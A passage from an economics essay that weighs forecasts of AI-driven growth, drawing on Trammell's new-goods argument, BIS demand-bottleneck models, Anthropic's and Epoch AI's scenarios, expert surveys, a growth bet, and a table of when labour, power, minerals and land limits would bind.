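| Afterwards | 100% | 0% | Ever more of good 1; 66 units of good 2 | 1.5% |

In the middle period, the two goods cost the same, and a second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2. People therefore use all the new capacity to make good 2. With continuous compounding, capacity grows 67-fold in 14 years. In the last period, each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, the value of another unit halves, so good 1's share of spending stays at 1/67. Growth of 100% in good 1 therefore adds 1.5% to GDP.

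After ten years of this, the quantity of good 1 has risen 22,000-fold and GDP has risen 16%. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have kept growing by 100% a year, but people would be worse off. At the end of the 14 years, u would be 4.2 instead of 66, and it would then rise by 1 a year in either case. That yearly gain in welfare counts as 1.5% GDP growth in the economy with good 2 and 100% in the one without it. Good 2 has limited measured GDP growth without limiting welfare or the output of good 1.

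Trammell notes that if there is a ceiling on the welfare people can get from good 1, GDP growth can fall to zero even if production of good 1 accelerates without limit. He suspects that the goods available today have such a ceiling.

In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel objects that the result comes almost entirely from the assumed preferences. Riedel shows this with an example that leaves out both the invention and the automation. Good 2 is available from the start, but people don't want it until they have enough of good 1, and its productivity always grows more slowly. GDP growth still starts at good 1's fast rate and falls towards good 2's slow rate. This is Baumol's effect again, and it happens because people lose interest in good 1 but not in good 2. Riedel concludes that economists would learn more by studying what people want, and that the past remains a reasonable guide, since AI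 gives no particular reason to expect such a switch.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but the timing need not be a coincidence. Technology that can automate all existing production would probably also make possible new kinds of goods, whose productivity might grow at very different rates. An economy growing at 30% a year would also reach unfamiliar levels of wealth within a decade or two. But for growth to stay slow, people would have to keep wanting new goods that are hard to improve, one after another. Trammell describes such a sequence, in which the output of every good eventually grows quickly but GDP never does. He doesn't consider it a strong reason to expect slow growth, and thinks advanced AI will more likely than not push world growth above 10% a year.

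More broadly, he warns that growth forecasts can be a poor guide to how disruptive AI will be. A country's military power, for instance, depends partly on how many drones it can build, which GDP at current prices may hardly reflect. Holding prices fixed doesn't solve the problem. Riedel estimates that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that the world now makes almost 10²¹ a year. At the 1949 price, they would be worth some ten billion times the world's actual output. Physical output is better measured directly, for example by tracking energy use.

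### When automation shrinks its own market

Demand would also limit physical output if firms stopped automating because too few customers could buy their products. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that this could happen because large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment. The shrinking consumer market may then offer too little reward for further innovation in AI.

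The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes a model in which AI capital can take over a growing share of tasks, and workers and owners of capital spend different fractions of their income. Firms pay for the next innovation only if they expect it to be profitable. As automation moves income from workers to AI investment, expected consumer sales fall until the next innovation is no longer worth its cost.

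A simplified version of the firm's decision illustrates why automation can stall early. An innovation that earns a profit of π this year is worth about

π/(r + d − g),

where r is the interest rate, d is the yearly chance that a rival's product replaces it, and g is the growth rate of its market. Let π be $2 billion, r 5% and d 15%. If the market grows by 2% a year, the innovation is worth $11 billion, but if it shrinks by 5% a year, the innovation is worth only $8 billion. A firm that would have to spend $10 billion on development therefore gives up as soon as it expects its market to shrink, even if sales are still high.

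The BIS builds four scenarios by varying how much can be automated and how far innovation relies on consumer demand. The natural rate of interest in the table is the inflation-adjusted rate that would keep the economy in balance.

| Scenario | Output growth | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a constant amount | Rises |
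| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Rises, then falls below its starting level |

With a demand bottleneck, automation stops partway, so labour's share of income falls less than it does with transformative AI, where it tends to zero. Workers still end up with a smaller share than in the first two scenarios, and growth eventually slows. The early years look like a boom with either a demand bottleneck or transformative AI, so we could not tell from rising growth and interest rates which of the two was under way.

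*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why firms might automate too much even if they all foresee the problem. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but all firms share the loss of that worker's spending. Suppose that automating a job saves one firm $10,000 a year, while the lost spending reduces the combined profits of 20 equal firms by $20,000. The firm's own share of that loss is only $1,000, so it automates the job, even though the 20 firms together end up $10,000 worse off. In the paper's model, the problem gets worse as AI becomes more productive, and it persists even when owners spend some of the profits.

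### Who else could do the buying

The consumer market can grow even as consumers' share of output falls, if output grows enough. If automation raised the investment share from 20% to 60%, consumers would buy 40% of output instead of 80%. Their purchases would return to the old level once output had doubled, which takes about seven years at 10% growth. The smaller share matters more if the cost of innovation grows with the economy, because the rewards for innovation then fall relative to its cost even while sales rise.

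Owners of capital can still spend or invest the money that doesn't go to workers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examines the popular idea that mass layoffs could shrink the economy, and concludes that the necessary conditions are probably too unrealistic. As he explains to Patel, the owners of capital would have to reach a point where they wanted to buy nothing more and left the extra money uninvested. Patel finds this hard to believe of a world with very capable AI, because data centres and chip factories would offer high returns. Imas does accept that automation could reduce demand enough to push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

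This is a good answer to predictions of a collapse, but it only partly answers the BIS, whose model already assumes that investment takes a growing share of output. The BIS's argument depends on whether innovators can profit from selling to investors. Some can, since a firm with a better chip or factory robot sells it to other firms. The BIS expects the five largest data-centre companies to invest over a trillion dollars in 2025 and 2026 combined. But these companies are investing because they expect someone to buy AI services eventually, and they will stop ordering chips if final customers don't appear.

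Investment could continue without many consumers if the owners of capital wanted wealth for its own sake or for influence. Trammell mentions people who compete to shape society and other people's beliefs, and who never find their fortune large enough if a rival has a bigger one. Even a few such owners could keep funding machines that build more machines for a long time.

Governments could also buy the new goods. Military spending took around 40% of American output at the peak of the Second World War, and aircraft makers innovated quickly even though consumers bought almost none of their planes. In an arms race, each country's purchases give its rivals a reason to buy more, so demand might not run out before energy or materials do. GDP would rise because statisticians count weapons at what they cost to make, but two countries that each doubled their arsenals might be no safer than before.

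Governments could instead support consumer demand by taxing part of the gains from AI and distributing them as cash or shares. This would directly weaken the BIS mechanism, because displaced workers could keep buying things. It would not solve the problem that Trammell describes, in which people have plenty of money but the goods they most want are slow to improve. It also could not create more hours of human attention, so people who wanted more of it would mostly bid up its price.

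## Forecasts that combine the limits

A forecast for the next decade has to combine the limits on labour, machines, energy and demand. Published forecasts differ widely, largely because each includes only some of these limits.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The Anthropic Institute published Korinek and colleagues' model of the years to 2030, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* credits the company's economics team with building it. Anthropic sells AI, which is a reason to check the model's assumptions carefully. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and write that the views are their own.

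The model sets σ at 0.5 and assumes that robots do not improve quickly and that AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers. AI's effect depends on how much work it can affect, how often people use it for that work, and how much it raises productivity when they do. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of all work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of the total. The scenarios differ in how far these numbers rise.

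| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
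| Capital stock compared with no AI | 2.3% higher | 13.8% higher | 56.3% higher |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Growth can reach 15% without robots because physical work limits the level of output, and in 2030 output is still far below that limit. According to the model's equations, output would be about 5.7 times its level without AI if AI did all cognitive work for free and everyone it displaced found another job. In the extreme scenario, output is only 1.3 times that level by 2030. At 15% a year, the economy would need another 11 years to reach the limit, though growth would slow before then.

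The ceiling is probably too high, because the cognitive group includes teachers, nurses and surgeons, much of whose work is physical. In a count for Epoch AI, Barnett classified only 34% of tasks as remote work. With that figure, the ceiling falls to about 2.1 times, and the economy would reach it in three or four years at the same pace.

The extreme scenario also requires a very large number of new machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for each 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. If it rose by only 1%, GDP in 2030 would be 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%. With no extra capital, the equations give a gain of only about 5%, even if everyone stays employed, because firms would have to divert machines from other uses to replace workers.

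The model's capital stock starts at 3.5 years of output and would have to grow by 56%. If the country paid for this expansion out of its own output, investment would have to average roughly three-quarters of GDP from mid-2026 to the end of 2029, compared with a quarter in the economy without AI. Even the substantial scenario would require more than a third of GDP. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They chose a high value because AI needs mostly computers, which companies can finance on a world market and install in a year or two. Foreign investors could pay for part of the expansion, but the new capital would still have to be built. This makes 15% growth by 2030 hard to believe, even if one accepts the scenario's assumptions about AI.

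Other omissions make the forecasts too low. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason their forecasts stop in 2030. They also leave out feedback from research to automation. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still needs physical work and a larger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. They think this figure is probably a lower bound. Two other simplifications make the forecasts too high. The model leaves out any fall in consumer spending when people lose their jobs, and it treats computers, power stations and factories as a single kind of capital, so it cannot represent a shortage of just one of them.

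According to Anthropic, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. The public's expectations fall between these two scenarios. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher by 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%.

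### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) produces much faster growth from less automation. Epoch AI finds that, with the model's default settings, world growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50–70% of tasks.

GATE's default σ is about 0.6, so a different assumption about σ does not explain the gap. At that value, the earlier formula for free tasks implies that making 30% of tasks free multiplies output by about 2.4 if all the freed workers and machines move to other tasks. Spread over five years, that is about 20% growth a year. Output can rise this fast in GATE because the model leaves out robotics and the time firms take to adopt new technology, and because people in the model invest on a vast scale. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.

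Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who describe these results for Epoch AI, tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

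This is good evidence that σ alone doesn't rule out very fast growth. It is weaker evidence about the coming decade, because none of the three changes represents slow robots, waits for electricity or the time it takes to build a factory. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they can't fully explain why actual investment is so far below the model's optimal level. They also mention omissions that make GATE's growth forecasts too low, such as TFP growth and the possibility that AI software improves itself. They conclude that people should not be highly confident either way.

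### What experts expect if AI advances rapidly

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to make slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and how fast GDP would grow in each case. This separated beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. These abilities count only if the machines are as cheap and reliable as people.

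The table gives the median forecasts of annual U.S. economic growth. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The AI experts are 27 people from industry and 25 from policy research.

| Group | Final sample | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, all scenarios considered | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
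| Superforecasters | 38 | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress a 47% chance. The median forecasts don't show how uncertain they were. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full range of forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid progress, the combined forecast put the chance of growth above 8.4% at one in ten.

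By assumption, the rapid scenario removes most of the limit on cognitive work and much of the limit on physical work. Yet the economists' median forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 would be only 25% higher than they otherwise expect. At σ = 0.5, free cognitive work alone would raise output by half even if nobody changed jobs. The economists must therefore expect very slow adoption, severe bottlenecks elsewhere, or large harms from AI that offset its benefits. Their most common explanation is that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. This is a good reason to expect modest growth until 2030, but it is less convincing for 2050, because employers would have had 20 years to adopt machines that already matched people on cost and reliability.

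The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and less cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between people willing to spend a day on the survey and those who weren't.

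### Five conditions and a bet

Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can turn this into double-digit growth. They argue that such growth within 10 to 15 years would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting their money to messy jobs, relational goods or scarce physical inputs.
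3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

A few years of double-digit growth may not require all five conditions, so it may be less improbable than the long list makes it look. Growth reaches 15% in Anthropic's extreme scenario even though AI does less than half of cognitive work and research contributes almost nothing. Binder's growth ceilings assume the production methods of 2017, so they may not hold if those methods change. The conditions on spending and investment are harder to avoid, because measured growth falls when spending shifts away from automated goods, and the extreme scenario requires investment far above normal rates of saving.

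Cyber incidents would have to be extremely destructive to slow growth for long, because a constant yearly loss lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. To take 5 percentage points off growth every year, the annual damage would have to keep rising by another 5% of GDP each year, or about $1.5 trillion at the economy's present size.

Moll has also bet on his view. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count.

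At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. The extreme scenario would narrowly win it for MacAskill's side, because its continuously compounded rate of 15.4% equals annual growth of between 16% and 17%. But the odds are an imperfect measure of what the bettors believe. If growth did explode, MacAskill's side would probably be much richer already, so the winnings would be worth less to them. They might therefore have refused these odds even if they thought the chance was somewhat above 20%.

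### Nine objections, rated in 2023

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu consider a longer period and a higher threshold. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, and ask whether this will happen by 2100 if AI can do most or all human work. They rate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent it. "Unlikely" means a probability of 10–33%, and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

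| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | What has changed since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Regulators have restricted some driverless cars, but a worldwide halt still looks hard to enforce |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Binder's estimates suggest that industry could double in a year or two |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Weaker for cognitive work, but robots still lag |
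| AI that does not reliably do what people want | Unlikely | Coding agents still fail at most research tasks that take people four to eight hours |
| Growth that statistics miss | Unlikely | Trammell has shown how new goods could hold down measured growth |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Models of automated research now give dates for an explosion that differ by decades |
| Preference for human-made goods | Very unlikely | Imas has found such a preference for art, but there is little evidence for most services |
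| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | Jones and Tonetti explain the steady growth by weak links, which could also delay the effects of AI |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely | Little |

If the objections were independent, and each had the probability at the middle of its range, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher estimate, roughly even odds, because several objections depend on the same facts. A higher σ, for example, would make human-made goods, unreliable AI and slow automation all less of an obstacle. Likewise, the chance that all five of Moll and Imas's conditions hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

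Newer evidence suggests that σ is lower than Erdil and Besiroglu thought. They considered 0.7 realistic and one-third conservative, but Jones and Tonetti now use 0.3 or less. Suppose that people still have to do a tenth of all tasks, and that workers whose tasks are automated move to those. Output can then rise about 2,200-fold at σ = 0.7 but only 27-fold at σ = 0.3. A 27-fold rise is still very large, but it amounts to growth of 30% a year only if it happens within about 12 years.

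Both sides extend their models far beyond anything economists have observed. Matt Clancy, an economist quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), points out that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. He doubts that growth models can be trusted so far from experience, because their simplifications may start to matter. This is a reason to distrust both precise dates for a growth explosion and certainty that one can't happen.

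Many of the numerical disagreements are smaller than they look. One person could consistently expect 4% growth until the late 2030s, give MacAskill's side of the bet a 15% chance, and think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not. Forecasters disagree mainly about when each limit will start to matter and how quickly people or machines could remove it.

### When each limit would bind

In the table, year 0 is the year in which AI can do nearly all cognitive work cheaply. Entries in italics are based mainly on judgement, and the others mainly on data. The column on levels and growth rates comes from the models rather than from direct observation.

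The range for physical labour allows a few years for robots to become capable enough and another five to ten for manufacturers to build enough of them. The entries for minerals and land depend on the size of the economy, so slow growth would postpone those limits by decades. The range for land comes from the ceilings given earlier for a fixed factor that accounts for 5% of costs.

| Limit | When it is likely to bind | Level or growth rate | What would relax it |
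|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining cognitive tasks and adoption | Now; *until about year 5 to 10* | Level, with growth set by the speed of adoption | More reliable AI; *firms that reorganise around it* |
| Physical labour | *From about year 0 until year 5 to 15* | Level, for as long as people must do the work | *Displaced workers who retrain, capable robots, production that needs fewer hands* |
| Equipment lead times | Now, for new factories; *throughout any boom, most severely in its first five years* | Growth rate | Higher investment and longer operating hours; *faster construction by robots* |
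| Power | Now, where sites wait for a grid connection; *for the whole economy, from about year 0 to year 10* | Growth rate | Generators on site and faster approval of connections; *cheaper solar panels and storage* |
| Minerals | Oil, after about one doubling of the capital stock with present methods; *copper, after three or more doublings* | Level if nothing can replace the mineral, otherwise a slightly lower growth rate | Aluminium in place of copper, and electricity in place of oil; *faster opening of mines* |
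| Land | Now, for homes in popular cities; *for the whole economy, after two to four doublings* | Level | Looser building rules; *new ways to get more from each hectare* |
| Human-provided goods | *From about year 5, possibly without end* | Level of measured GDP, but not of physical output | *New machine-made goods that people want more, or a weaker preference for human service* |
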